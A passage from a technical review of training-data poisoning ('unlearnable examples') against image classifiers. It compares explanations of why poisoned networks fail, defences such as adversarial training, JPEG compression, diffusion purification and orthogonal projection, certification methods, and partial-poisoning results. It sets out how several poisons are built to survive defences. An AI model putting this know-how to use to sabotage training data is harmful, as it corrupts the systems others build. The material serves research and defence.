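A more basic problem is that FGSM detected something while the network could still generalise. With half its data poisoned by PIL, the network reached 89.73% on clean pictures, slightly more than the comparison network. The success of PIL's linear surrogate shows that a pattern a linear model can learn is enough to spoil training, but it doesn't show that the spoiled network has become linear.

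Liu and colleagues also made a measurement that seems more informative, comparing the gradients of the loss with respect to the parameters for clean pictures of the same class. In a network trained on clean data, the average cosine similarity of these gradients was between 0.10 and 0.20, depending on the class. In the poisoned networks it was between 0.27 and 0.73. The neural tangent kernel also compares parameter gradients, so this suggests that poisoned networks treat different pictures of a class as much more alike. Like the FGSM results, this is a correlation, and nobody has shown that the greater similarity between gradients causes the lower accuracy.

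### Flat loss surfaces

Ye and colleagues look at training itself. Their measure, sharpness-aware learnability, takes one layer of the network at a time and finds the largest change in training loss that a small nudge to its weights can cause:

maximum of |L(θ_l + v) − L(θ_l)| over all nudges v of length at most 0.05

Here θ_l denotes the weights of layer l. Ye and colleagues argue that a layer can't learn much when the loss surface is flat, because changing the weights barely changes the loss. They use a network trained on clean data to set a threshold between learnable and unlearnable parameters. They then average the number of learnable parameters over training and divide the poisoned network's average by the clean network's. They call this ratio the unlearnable distance, and a value near zero means the dataset is strongly unlearnable.

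On CIFAR-10 the ratio was 0.157 for one-pixel noise, 0.187 for error-minimising noise, 0.301 for DeepConfuse, 0.343 for synthetic noise and 0.464 for the robust version of error-minimising noise. For error-maximising noise it was 1.639. Ye and colleagues respond that error-maximising poisons are not true unlearnable examples, because the network keeps learning from them but learns the wrong things. The distinction is reasonable, but it means flatness can't explain in general why poisoned models fail.

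Their results on 100 classes of ImageNet show this more clearly. Error-minimising and error-maximising noise both reduced accuracy to 1.20%, but their ratios were 0.011 and 2.269 respectively. DeepConfuse, synthetic, one-pixel and robust error-minimising noise all reduced accuracy to 5% or less and had ratios above 1. Most of the successful poisons on that dataset therefore made the loss surface sharper by this measure.

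Where the loss surface does become flat, the flatness may result from the shortcut rather than cause the failure. A network that quickly learns to read the noise reaches a training loss close to zero, which leaves little loss for a small change to the weights to alter. In other work, researchers usually associate flat regions with better generalisation, and some training methods are designed to find them. Showing that flatness causes the failure would require producing it without giving the network a shortcut.

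### Accuracy below chance

Most of these explanations describe a network that has learned too little about the images. Such a network should score close to chance on clean images. These explanations can't easily explain accuracy below chance, such as the 1.20% to which NTGA reduced one network on MNIST, or the 6.25% to which class-targeted error-maximising noise reduced ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

Mutual information does not explain why a network would be wrong more often than chance, because such a network must have learned something about the right answers. A flat loss surface does not explain it either, and a shortcut made of random patterns would not make the network favour one wrong class over another.

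The fragile-features explanation predicts such errors for class-targeted noise. Liu and colleagues mention that SEP's networks also map one class onto another. PIL could have a similar effect, because it teaches a network to associate each class with the reverse of its own linear pattern, but its results on CIFAR-10 stay above 10%.

NTGA's objective is a likely reason. The poisoner maximises the loss on clean pictures, and cross-entropy is far higher for a confident wrong answer than for an even guess. In the one-point example, the poison produced wrong answers by reversing the sign of the weight. The MNIST budget of 0.3 gives the poisoner plenty of room to do something similar to digits. On CIFAR-10, where the budget is 8/255, networks trained on NTGA's poisoned data have stayed above chance.

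Accuracy slightly below 10% isn't always a sign of systematic error. Error-minimising noise reduced ResNet-50's accuracy to 7.66% on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Some digits are rarer than others in SVHN, so a network could score that low by predicting the same rare digit for every picture. A table of which digits the network confuses would distinguish this from systematic error, and so would the relabelling test that Fowl and colleagues used.

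## Countermeasures that recover clean accuracy

Most of these poisons depend on a pattern that predicts the label but is too faint for a person to notice. A trainer can recover much of the lost accuracy by making the network ignore that pattern, or by removing it from the images before training.

### Adversarial training and its guarantee

In adversarial training, the trainer attacks the network while it learns. Before each update, the trainer's software alters every picture in the batch to raise the network's current loss, then trains on the altered pictures with their given labels:

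choose θ to minimise the average of max L(θ, x + δ, y), with every entry of δ between −ρ and ρ

The maximum is over δ, and ρ is the trainer's own budget. According to *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Lue Tao and others first used adversarial training against unlearnable examples in 2021.

Tao's group also proved a guarantee. Suppose the poisoner has turned a clean picture x into x + p, with no entry of p larger than ε. If ρ is at least ε, the trainer's search around x + p includes the original picture, because −p is one of the permitted changes. The worst loss in that region can't be smaller than the loss at x:

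L(θ, x, y) ≤ max L(θ, x + p + δ, y)

Averaging this over the data shows that the ordinary risk (expected loss) on clean data is at most the adversarial risk on poisoned data. The inequality holds for any model and any way of choosing p. A trainer who gets the adversarial risk low therefore also limits the clean risk, without seeing a clean picture.

The guarantee is of little use if the adversarial risk stays high. In the one-point example, the poisoner moves the training point from 0.2 to −0.1. A trainer with ρ = 0.3 must then try to fit label 1 to every input from −0.4 to 0.2. No line through the origin fits both ends, so the best weight is 0, and the model learns nothing from the data. Its squared loss at the clean point is 0.5, compared with 2.56 for the ordinary poisoned model at ηt = 100.

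In practice, PGD only approximates the maximum, so the measured loss may be lower than the true adversarial loss. A low loss on the training set also guarantees only that the model fits the original versions of those images. As in ordinary training, it may still fail to generalise to new ones.

Adversarial training often works even when the guarantee's condition isn't met. Most experiments don't meet it, since they use ρ = 4/255 against poison with a budget of 8/255. In Huang, Styborski and colleagues (2024), *Leveraging Imperfect Restoration for Data Availability Attack*, adversarial training raised ResNet-18's clean test accuracy from 32.53% to 89.31% when CIFAR-10 was poisoned with error-minimising noise. Changes half the size of the poison are apparently enough to make many poison patterns unreliable.

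The method lowers accuracy when the training data is clean. In the same experiments, ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 93.86% to 89.57% on CIFAR-10, and from 77.66% to 69.76% on 100 classes of ImageNet. The researchers used ten PGD steps before each update, so training takes roughly eleven times as much computation. Dang, Sura and Xiong (2026) point out in *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets* that raising ρ to match a stronger poison lowers accuracy further.

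### Poisons that survive adversarial training

Hapuarachchi and Xiong adversarially trained VGG-19, an older convolutional network, on eight poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, with ρ = 4/255. They expect about 85% accuracy on clean data.

| Poison | Clean test accuracy after adversarial training (%) |
|---|---|
| Synthetic | 85.84 |
| Error-maximising | 85.11 |
| DeepConfuse | 84.91 |
| NTGA | 83.41 |
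| Autoregressive | 79.94 |
| Error-minimising | 72.41 |
| Robust error-minimising | 51.09 |
| One-pixel | 12.20 |

NTGA loses nearly all its effect. Hapuarachchi and Xiong suggest computing its poison with an adversarially trained surrogate, but nobody seems to have tried this.

One-pixel noise survives because it can change its one pixel by most of the range from black to white, which is more than the guarantee allows. The original picture then lies far outside the region that the trainer searches, so the inequality no longer applies. The shortcut also stays reliable during training, because a change of 4/255 can't hide a pixel that has shifted by a hundred levels or more.

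Robust error-minimising noise stays within 8/255 and exploits the gap between its own budget and the trainer's. It already allows for the worst further change of up to 4/255, so training with ρ = 4/255 doesn't remove the shortcut. Because of the guarantee, its designers couldn't raise that allowance to 8/255. A network with a low loss after every further change of 8/255 would also have a low loss on the clean pictures, so the poison would have trained it to recognise them. A trainer who accepts the drawbacks of a larger ρ can therefore weaken this noise. A later version, stable error-minimising noise, replaces the worst-case change with random ones. In tests by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, it held an adversarially trained ResNet-18 to 32.43% accuracy, but VGG-19 reached 65.03%.

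The figures depend heavily on who ran the experiment. For one-pixel noise and VGG-19, Wang, Zhang and colleagues got 43.74% instead of 12.20%. For error-minimising noise and ResNet-18, they got 69.72%, about 20 percentage points less than Huang, Styborski and colleagues got.

Adversarial training can restore clean accuracy without fully restoring the robustness it was designed for. Hapuarachchi and Xiong describe tests by Tao, Feng and colleagues in which networks adversarially trained on clean data withstood evasion attacks about half the time. Training on images altered by NTGA lowered that rate slightly, and DeepConfuse and error-maximising noise lowered it more. The group's "stability attack", which targets this robustness directly, lowered it the most.

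### Removing the pattern before training

Processing the pictures is usually cheaper. Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested several methods on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. These are some of their results, as clean test accuracy in per cent:

| Poison | No defence | Greyscale | JPEG | Augmentation | Projection | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising | 18.26 | 89.09 | 78.91 | 82.08 | 64.37 | 82.07 |
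| Robust error-minimising | 25.81 | 66.16 | 80.99 | 43.34 | 30.18 | 82.05 |
| Error-maximising (class-targeted) | 31.41 | 20.99 | 81.32 | 66.46 | 46.35 | 86.33 |
| Self-Ensemble Protection | 9.42 | 9.66 | 81.12 | 22.79 | 12.58 | 82.59 |
| Synthetic | 22.73 | 67.83 | 79.50 | 85.93 | 89.73 | 84.58 |
| Autoregressive | 11.68 | 38.87 | 81.33 | 45.83 | 29.45 | 87.16 |
| One-pixel | 25.32 | 27.33 | 80.87 | 46.55 | 88.98 | 61.47 |
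| CUDA | 25.48 | 22.89 | 43.31 | 40.78 | 28.66 | 34.18 |

Converting a picture to greyscale removes differences between its colour channels, so a poison that changes hue but hardly changes brightness disappears. This evidently happens to error-minimising noise. NTGA should also be vulnerable when its perturbations mostly change hue, as they can with a short stopping time, and Hapuarachchi and Xiong cite results showing that greyscale weakens it. The conversion does nothing against a pattern of light and dark, such as class-targeted error-maximising noise.

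JPEG compression removes fine detail. It splits the picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern, the fine ones most heavily. This rounds faint pixel-to-pixel noise to zero. One-pixel noise probably fails for a similar reason, because a single changed pixel adds only a little to each wave pattern in its block. The blur from CUDA's filters survives because it mostly affects detail that JPEG would have discarded anyway.

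The results in the JPEG column look similar partly because compression itself limits accuracy. When Huang, Styborski and colleagues combined greyscale with JPEG at quality 10 out of 100, a network trained on clean pictures reached only 82.40% accuracy. The combination recovered nearly all the accuracy lost to the poison, but the result was still about 11 points lower than with unprotected data.

Poisoners can adapt their noise to a particular filter. Hapuarachchi and Xiong mention that Zhuoran Liu and others recomputed error-minimising and synthetic noise to withstand greyscale, and that ARMOR, a 2025 method, chooses likely augmentations while it generates the noise. Neither line of work seems to have produced a hardened version of NTGA.

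### Stronger augmentation

Random crops and flips don't defeat most of these poisons, and neither do some stronger methods in common use. Against error-minimising noise, Huang, Styborski and colleagues got a clean accuracy of 36.18% with Cutout, which blanks out a square; 38.40% with CutMix, which pastes in a patch of another picture; and 54.19% with Mixup, which blends two pictures. CutMix does work against one-pixel noise, because the pasted patch can cover the altered pixel or bring in one from another class. It raised accuracy from 27.24% to 85.27%, whereas adversarial training gave 20.10%.

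UEraser, by Qin and others, applies the idea of adversarial training to augmentations. For each picture it generates several heavily distorted versions, with shuffled colour channels, fractal distortions and other random changes, and trains on the one with the highest loss. Versions in which the poison's shortcut still works have a low loss, so this selection favours distortions that break the shortcut. After an initial phase, UEraser uses one random distortion per picture. Using it doesn't require knowing the poison's budget, and it removes the exact colour and arrangement of the poison's pattern.

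Dang and colleagues tested UEraser on six poisoned versions of CIFAR-10. ResNet-18 reached 91.93% accuracy with clean training data and between 83.88% and 90.21% with the poisoned versions, with the highest figure for NTGA. If the NTGA result holds up, UEraser is the best defence against that attack, with almost no loss of accuracy, though it increases training from about 30 passes through the data to 200.

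The augmentation column in the table above shows much worse results for the same method. On data poisoned with Self-Ensemble Protection, Dang and colleagues report 89.74% accuracy, while Wang, Zhang and colleagues report 22.79%. With autoregressive noise, they report 89.36% and 45.83% respectively. Dang and colleagues trained for 200 passes with a small step size, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained for 80 with a larger one, which may explain part of the gap. The order of the distortions also matters. With error-minimising noise, one poorly ordered combination gave 69.24% instead of 83.88%. If a paper introducing a new poison reports a low score for this defence, that is therefore only weak evidence that the poison resists it.

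Dang and colleagues also tried to learn the distortions. They trained a surrogate on poisoned pictures until it relied on the shortcut, then used gradient ascent to find the combinations of up to 18 operations that most raised its loss. ResNet-18 reached 85.88% with NTGA when they tuned the method on NTGA's pictures, but only 54.95% with NTGA and 22.10% with autoregressive noise when they tuned it on error-minimising noise. UEraser's fixed distortions did better in every case, so a trainer who doesn't know which poison is present has little reason to use the learned ones.

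### Projecting out separable noise

Sandoval-Segura and others turned the linear separability of many poisons into a defence, called orthogonal projection. The trainer fits a linear classifier to the poisoned pictures, which gives one list of weights for each class. These lists point in the directions along which a linear model can best predict the labels, and with a separable poison they largely trace the poison. If the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the same directions, the trainer replaces each picture x with

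x − QQᵀx

For CIFAR-10, projection removes ten of the 3,072 directions, so the photograph remains recognisable. Hapuarachchi and Xiong report that projection raised the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on images altered by NTGA from 40.78% to 82.21%.

The table shows that the method works against only some kinds of noise. Synthetic and one-pixel noise, which a linear classifier can fit perfectly, lose nearly all their effect, while autoregressive noise, which it can't, keeps most of its effect. Self-Ensemble Protection also remains effective. Separable noise can spread over more directions than the ten that the classifier finds, and a poisoner who knows about the defence could presumably spread it this way deliberately.

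### Purification

A diffusion model learns to generate pictures by removing noise step by step. AVATAR, by Dolatabadi and others, uses a pretrained diffusion model to clean poisoned data. It adds enough random noise to each picture to hide the perturbation, then uses the model to remove all the noise. The model restores features typical of photographs, so it leaves out the perturbation, which is a faint artificial pattern. According to Hapuarachchi and Xiong, AVATAR works against NTGA and against error-minimising and error-maximising noise, and it works better than Cutout, CutMix and Mixup.

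The diffusion column in the table shows results for ECLIPSE, a related method. It was the most effective defence in the table against four of the eight poisons. It did less well against one-pixel noise, because the change is too large for the added noise to mask, and against CUDA, because the poisoned images look too much like ordinary blurred photographs for the diffusion model to correct.

An autoencoder can also remove the faint pattern. It compresses a picture into a short code, then reconstructs the picture from that code. Yi Yu and others limit how much information the code can carry, so the reconstruction keeps the main content but loses the pattern. They report better results than AVATAR on pictures altered by NTGA.

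The trainer needs a purifier that has learned what unpoisoned pictures look like. Suitable models are easy to find for everyday photographs, but a trainer working with an unusual kind of medical scan might have no clean examples to build one from, which would make the data owner's protection stronger.

### Starting from a pretrained network

Many trainers unintentionally weaken the poison by starting from a network already trained on other images. In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained all layers of an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 on poisoned CIFAR-10. With error-minimising noise, the network reached 61.82% accuracy on clean test images, compared with 16.42% for the same kind of network trained from random parameters. The pretrained network reached 74.46% with robust error-minimising noise, 54.20% with synthetic noise and 84.10% when trained on clean data.

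A network with random parameters learns the shortcut more easily than it learns to recognise ships and birds. A pretrained network already has features for recognising objects, so it can easily learn to connect them to the labels too. To test this explanation, Li and colleagues replaced the pretrained layers with random ones a few at a time, and accuracy on poisoned data fell steadily. They also found that the pretrained network's parameters moved about as far on poisoned data as on clean data, whereas the parameters of the network trained from scratch moved much less on poisoned data than on clean data.

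Some of the 61.82% must come from what the network had learned from ImageNet rather than from the owner's pictures. The difference matters to an owner who wants to stop others from benefiting from the data. A comparison with a pretrained network given only a handful of clean CIFAR-10 pictures would help separate the two, but Li and colleagues don't report one.

Computing the old poison with a pretrained surrogate barely helps. Error-minimising noise made this way still left 59.84%. Li and colleagues therefore changed the objective. Their attack, BAIT, gives each class its own pattern. Write x_i for a picture of class i and δ_j for the pattern of class j:

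choose the patterns to minimise the average of L(θ*, x_i + δ_j, j) for different classes i and j,

where θ* is the θ that minimises the average of L(θ, x_i + δ_i, i).

The inner problem is ordinary training on the published data, with the bird pattern on pictures of birds and the ship pattern on pictures of ships. The outer problem puts the bird pattern on a picture of a ship and requires the network to predict "bird". Error-minimising noise only has to indicate the same label as the photograph, so a pretrained network can fit the label from the photograph instead. BAIT's pattern has to determine the prediction even when the photograph shows a different class. A pattern that can do this is a stronger clue to the label than the pretrained features, so the network comes to rely on it during training.

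The poisoner approximates the two-level problem by copying the surrogate and training the copy for one step. It then measures how well the patterns override the photographs and updates the generator network that produces the patterns. The surrogate takes its own training step, and the cycle repeats. The wrong classes get harder over three stages, starting with the class the surrogate most easily confuses with the right one, moving to random classes, and ending with the least similar class. Accuracy after poisoning was 23.68% with only the first stage, 20.60% with the first two and 14.40% with all three.

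BAIT also worked on networks pretrained on other datasets, and it lowered accuracy to 10.18% on a ResNet-18 trained from scratch. It resists moderate JPEG compression, with accuracy at 27.48% at quality 20. At quality 10, accuracy rises to 68.08%, close to the 73.95% for clean images compressed the same way. Li and colleagues argue that such compression visibly damages the images, but a trainer may accept that damage.

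They don't report results for adversarial training, projection or purification. The lack of projection results is the most worrying, because BAIT adds one fixed pattern to every image in a class. Huang, Styborski and colleagues leave poisons of this kind out of their comparison because a trainer can recover the pattern from the average image of the class.

### Learning without labels

A trainer can also learn features from the poisoned pictures without using their labels. SimCLR makes two randomly cropped and recoloured copies of each picture and trains a network to give both copies similar features. A pattern that cropping or recolouring destroys does not help with this task, so the network does not learn it. The trainer then uses the labels to fit a linear classifier to the learned features.

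In the tests by Huang, Styborski and colleagues, this gave accuracies of 88.45% with error-minimising noise, 86.86% with autoregressive noise and 87.79% with one-pixel noise, compared with 90.55% on clean data. Contrastive Poison, designed for such training, lowered accuracy to 73.08%, but it had almost no effect on ordinary training with labels (93.59%). A data owner who doesn't know which training method someone else will use therefore can't tell which of the two kinds of protection will work.

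### Noise built to survive several defences

Two attacks try to withstand the whole range of defences at once, and both give up the usual limit of 8/255 per colour value.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues combine two perturbations in DUNE. One is fine noise within 8/255 that moves each picture towards a fixed wrong class, much like class-targeted error-maximising noise but computed against five networks together. The other adds a constant to each colour channel, so that all the ships might become slightly redder. Visual-similarity scores, rather than ε, limit this tint. The tint survives JPEG compression because JPEG preserves a block's average colour better than its other features, and the fine noise survives conversion to greyscale.

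Their tests of the separate parts support this explanation. With the fine noise alone, ResNet-18's accuracy was 80.65% after JPEG compression and 9.82% after greyscale conversion. With the tint alone, it was 31.93% after JPEG and 64.44% after greyscale. With both, it was 24.96% under adversarial training, 28.88% under JPEG and 57.49% under diffusion purification.

But a tint is easy to remove once someone suspects it. Rescaling each colour channel separately in every picture cancels a constant shift, and when Wang, Zhang and colleagues combined this with JPEG compression, accuracy rose to 67.97%. On 100 classes of ImageNet, the augmentation defence alone raised the accuracy of models trained on DUNE's pictures from 6.78% to 49.22%, about the same as with older poisons.

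CUDA's main drawback is that it visibly blurs the pictures. Huang, Styborski and colleagues reduce the blur with a method called Imperfect Restoration Poisoning. It first applies CUDA's random filter for each class, then a second filter for the class, fitted by least squares to predict each original pixel from the blurred pixels around it. The second filter sharpens the pictures but can't undo the blur exactly, which leaves a fine texture characteristic of the class. On a standard scale of similarity to the original, where 1 means identical, the pictures score 0.775, compared with 0.561 for CUDA.

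On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 10.39% without a defence, 29.42% under greyscale and JPEG, 32.21% under adversarial training, and 43.24% under SimCLR training, the highest in their tests. Every other poison in their comparison let accuracy reach at least 66% in at least one test. They did not test purification, projection or COIN, a defence that targets this type of poison by applying random matrix transformations to the pictures. In tests by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, COIN raised accuracy on pictures poisoned with CUDA from 25.48% to 72.02%. Until someone tries COIN on the new method, 43.24% is only a lower limit on the accuracy a trainer could recover.

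### Certificates that do not use kernels

All these defences could fail against a new poison. A certificate would rule that out, and some certificates apply to networks of ordinary width, unlike the NTK certificates described earlier.

Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, keep track of every parameter value that training could reach if a poisoner altered up to n examples. Each parameter has a lower and an upper limit, which coincide at the start. At each training step, their algorithm

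1. bounds the gradient of every unaltered example in the batch, for all parameter values within the current limits;
2. does the same for altered versions of each example;
3. assumes that the n most harmful alterations happen, and adds up the results;
4. moves each lower limit by the most negative possible update and each upper limit by the most positive.

After training, a prediction that is correct for every parameter value within the limits is safe from any permitted poison.

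The one-point example shows how the limits become too wide. The weight starts at 0, the step size is 1, and the poisoner may place the training point anywhere from −0.1 to 0.5. After one step the weight lies between −0.1 and 0.5, which is exact. After two steps the algorithm gives −0.205 to 1.025, but the true range is −0.199 to 0.875. The algorithm combines the lowest weight, which requires the point to be at −0.1, with the gradient for a point at 0.5. With many parameters, the limits are also too wide because the algorithm picks the n worst examples separately for each parameter. The gap between the limits can only grow from step to step.

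Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, avoid this slack by writing the poison, every training step and the final test as one optimisation problem. Its solution gives both the worst possible attack and an exact certificate. They could solve it only for models with a single linear layer. On a synthetic dataset with 100 training points, the solver proved its answer optimal within an hour for up to five flipped labels, but not for six. The older method gave no guarantees on these small datasets.

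Both certificates assume that the trainer's random start and the order of the data are fixed. More importantly, they are useful when a poisoner controls a limited number of examples, whereas a generalisation attack usually alters every image. No existing certificate of this kind comes close to covering 50,000 altered images and a network the size of ResNet-18.

### What a data owner can rely on

A trainer with a few clean validation pictures can try each defence and keep the best result, so the highest accuracy across defences is a better measure of a poison's protection than the average, which papers on new poisons often report. For DUNE on ResNet-18, the average is 23.29% and the highest is 67.97%. The highest is at least 81% for every older poison in the table above except CUDA, and about 90% for NTGA, if UEraser works as well as Dang and colleagues found.

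Trainers can sometimes detect the poison without clean images. Hapuarachchi and Xiong point out that it is a warning sign when a linear classifier fits a set of photographs almost perfectly. This check would reveal NTGA but not autoregressive noise.

The protection looks more durable on larger photographs. On 100 classes of ImageNet, training on clean data gave 77.66% accuracy. Huang, Styborski and colleagues recovered at most 62.06% on data protected with synthetic noise and 36.34% on data protected with CUDA. They did not test every existing defence, so these figures are also lower limits on the accuracy that can be recovered.

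An owner can reasonably expect to spoil the data for someone who scrapes it and trains a network from scratch without checking, and to make a more careful trainer use extra computation and perhaps lose a few points of accuracy. Anything beyond that depends on defences that don't exist yet. Robust error-minimising noise appeared in 2022 to counter adversarial training, and by 2023 JPEG compression had defeated it. CUDA appeared in 2023 and resisted compression, and COIN followed in 2025. Dang and colleagues argue that automatic searches for distortions will make it even harder for owners to prepare, because the search can shift to whatever operations an owner has overlooked. They haven't tested this against an owner who adapts, and their own search did worse than a fixed list. Even without such tools, owners face a difficult task, since a photograph posted today has to withstand every method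 invented while copies of it still circulate.

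## When only part of the training data is poisoned

In nearly all the experiments so far, every training picture was poisoned, but a trainer who scrapes the web usually ends up with a mix of clean and poisoned pictures. Yuan and Wu poisoned only a fraction of CIFAR-10 and trained their fully connected network and DenseNet-121 on the result. NTGA did more damage than the Return Favor Attack and DeepConfuse, but test accuracy did not fall much, because the networks could still learn from the clean pictures.

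Liu and colleagues repeated the test with ResNet-18 and eight kinds of poison. These are some of their clean test accuracies, in per cent, at different poisoning rates:

| Training data | 10% | 50% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTGA mixture | 91.48 | 89.61 | 81.13 | 71.49 | 30.22 |
| Error-minimising mixture | 92.70 | 89.45 | 82.15 | 70.37 | 24.82 |
| PIL mixture | 92.95 | 89.34 | 82.26 | 76.97 | 12.87 |
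| Error-maximising mixture (class-targeted) | 91.55 | 89.79 | 83.92 | 80.40 | 19.11 |
| Self-Ensemble Protection mixture | 91.53 | 90.01 | 85.70 | 82.47 | 8.94 |
| Clean part alone | 90.8–92.0 | 81.9–88.6 | 79.0–81.3 | 68.8–71.1 | – |

Poisoning half the pictures with NTGA lowers test accuracy by about two percentage points. Going from 90% to 100% lowers it by 41 points, so poisoning the last 5,000 pictures does far more damage than poisoning the first 45,000. Lu and colleagues found a similarly steep drop with error-minimising noise, where accuracy was 86.85% with 80% of the data poisoned and 19.93% with all of it poisoned.

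### The clean part as a baseline

At a poisoning rate of 90%, accuracy with NTGA is 20 points lower, but this drop can be explained by the loss of 45,000 clean pictures, since a network trained on the remaining 5,000 alone does no better. The last row of the table gives this baseline as a range over five repeats. At 50%, four repeats gave about 88% and one gave 81.87%, so a gap of two or three points between a mixture and its baseline means little.

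When 90% of the training data is poisoned, pictures altered by NTGA or by error-minimising noise add almost nothing to accuracy over this baseline, while those altered by Self-Ensemble Protection add more than ten points. The ranking of the eight poisons at 90% is nearly the reverse of their ranking at 100%, with a rank correlation of −0.88 between the accuracies at the two rates. Self-Ensemble Protection is the strongest at 100% and the weakest at 90%, and NTGA goes from weakest to second strongest.

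One possible reason is that clean pictures contradict some poisons but not others. Class-targeted noise trains a network to associate the fragile features of birds with the label "ship", while clean pictures of birds pair those features with the label "bird". Error-minimising noise never appears on clean pictures, so a network can still use the noise where it is present and the photograph where it is not. Autoregressive noise doesn't fit this explanation, because it is also absent from clean pictures and still left accuracy at 79.55%. Nobody seems to have tested the idea directly.

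Liu and colleagues also compared the effect of PIL's poisoned pictures on accuracy with that of clean ones. For a trainer with 5,000 clean pictures, adding 45,000 poisoned ones raised accuracy by no more than adding another 5,000 clean ones would have. In every mixture they tried with between 10% and 80% clean data, the poisoned pictures raised accuracy by no more than extra clean pictures equal to 20% of the dataset would have.

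### Adding nothing and doing harm

A data owner mainly wants the poisoned pictures to be worthless to the trainer. Liu and colleagues' criterion is that if 70% of the pictures are poisoned, the network should perform as though it had trained only on the other 30%. By that standard, NTGA works well when poisoned and clean pictures are mixed, even though the trainer ends up with a good model. Yuan and Wu suggest that trainers may then discard the poisoned pictures, which may be all the owner wants. If only 10% of the pictures are poisoned, though, the trainer would notice no problem with the accuracy and have no reason to look for them.

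The owner's poisoning has a visible effect when the training data contains no similar clean pictures. When Liu and colleagues poisoned only the birds in CIFAR-10, the network's predictions for clean birds were almost random, while it remained accurate on the other nine classes. Only 10% of the training data was poisoned, but this left no clean birds to learn from. Likewise, the training data in Huang and colleagues' face-recognition experiment contained no clean pictures of the 50 protected people.

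But a saboteur needs the poisoned pictures to make the model worse than it would have been without them, and the poisons in the table fail by that standard. Some of the mixtures that Liu and colleagues tested scored below their baseline, but only by amounts that could easily be chance.

The FGSM tests showed that the poisoned pictures do leave the network more vulnerable to evasion, which might help a saboteur who also plans to attack the finished model.

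### Why the clean pictures win

Liu and colleagues explain these results with an argument about gradients. Let α be the poisoning rate, g_c the average gradient of the loss on the clean pictures, and g_u the average gradient on the poisoned ones. A training step follows the weighted sum (1 − α)g_c + αg_u. If the step size η is small, the loss on the clean pictures changes by

−η [(1 − α)|g_c|² + α g_c · g_u]

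The first term is the progress due to the clean pictures, and the second is the influence of the poisoned ones. The poisoned pictures help the network learn from the clean ones if the two gradients point in similar directions, and hinder it if they point in opposite directions. Liu and colleagues assume that the gradients are perpendicular throughout training, so the second term is zero. The clean loss then falls as it would if the trainer used only the clean part with a step size of (1 − α)η.

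The assumption fails in the one-point example. Suppose the training set contains the clean point at 0.2 and a poisoned point at −0.1, both with label 1. The model has only one weight, so the two gradients can't be perpendicular, and at the start they point in opposite directions. Training to the end gives a weight of 2, so the output at 0.2 is 0.4 instead of 1. With three copies of the poisoned point, the output falls to about −0.29, which has the wrong sign. In a network with millions of parameters, however, fitting the noise need not disturb the parameters that matter for the photographs.

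To check the assumption, Liu and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the gradients for clean pictures and for their poisoned versions. For NTGA, the similarity was 0.67 before training and 0.99 after one pass through the data. From the fifth pass to the tenth, it stayed within 0.08 of zero. The assumption is wrong for the first few passes, when poisoned pictures move the network's weights in much the same direction as clean ones. This may be why some poisoned pictures increase accuracy slightly.

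A larger gap in the check is that its networks trained only on poisoned pictures. A network that also trains on clean ones will have different parameters, and its gradients might not behave the same way. The theorem also covers the training loss over one small step, while the question is about test accuracy after thousands of steps. And assuming that the gradients are perpendicular already assumes most of the conclusion, since it amounts to saying that the poisoned pictures don't interfere. So the argument describes the poisons that Liu and colleagues tested reasonably well, but it doesn't prove that every partial poison fails.

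By the same formula, a step raises the clean loss only if g_u has a component pointing against g_c that is more than (1 − α)/α times as long as g_c. That component must be longer than g_c at a poisoning rate of 50%, and more than about 32 times as long at 3%. This condition is easier to meet late in training, when the network fits the clean pictures well and g_c is small.

### Adding pictures instead of altering them

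A saboteur usually can't alter data that the trainer already has, and may only be able to add new examples. Lu and colleagues consider this the more realistic threat. The main limit is how many examples the saboteur can add, and *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* (2024) gives 3% of the training set as a typical figure. The original data stays clean, so even a saboteur who doubles the size of the training set controls only half of it.

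Lu and colleagues treat the problem as the Stackelberg game described earlier, with the poisoner moving first. The poisoner is a generator network that takes in training pictures with their labels and outputs altered copies, which are added to the training set with the same labels. The generator first learns to reproduce its input, so that the copies look like ordinary pictures. The attack then alternates between one update to the generator and 20 updates to a classifier trained on both the clean and added pictures.

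To estimate the trainer's response, the generator's update uses the formula from convex models, dθ*/dP = −H⁻¹M, at whatever parameters the classifier has reached. That formula can be wrong for a deep network, so the case for the method rests on its results. With additions equal to 3% of the training set, the clean test accuracies were as follows, in per cent:

| Data and model | No poison | Mislabelled pictures added | Optimised pictures added |
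|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 92.35 | 90.83 | 89.56 |
| MNIST, fully connected network | 98.04 | 97.99 | 96.54 |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 99.13 | 99.12 | 98.02 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | 69.44 | 68.99 | 65.15 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.95 | 94.79 | 89.41 |

In this setting the clean part is the whole original training set, so the first column is the baseline and any drop below it is damage done by the added pictures. The loss of 5.54 points more than doubles ResNet-18's error rate. Adding the same number of pictures with error-minimising noise lowered accuracy by only 0.19 points. That comparison favours the optimised pictures, because Lu and colleagues put no explicit limit on how much the generator may change a picture.

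The attack's effect depends on who moves first in the game and which loss the poisoner maximises. When the trainer moved first, the attack lowered the accuracy of the convolutional network for MNIST by 0.47 points instead of 1.11. When the poisoner maximised the training loss instead of the loss on held-out clean pictures, the network's accuracy rose slightly, to 99.55%.

The attack also takes a lot of computation. Poisoning for ResNet-18 took 162 hours on eight graphics processors, and adding many more pictures increased the damage only modestly. A defence called Sever, which removed the 3% of training examples with the most unusual gradients, reduced the loss on the MNIST convolutional network from 1.11 points to 0.98. Lu and colleagues say Sever significantly weakens the attack, but that seems overstated for a difference of that size.

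The exact-gradient attack by Engstrom and colleagues did even more damage with a similar share of poisoned data. So poisoning a small share of the pictures can do real harm, but faint noise designed to cover a whole training set is unsuited to doing it.

### Language models and the 250 documents

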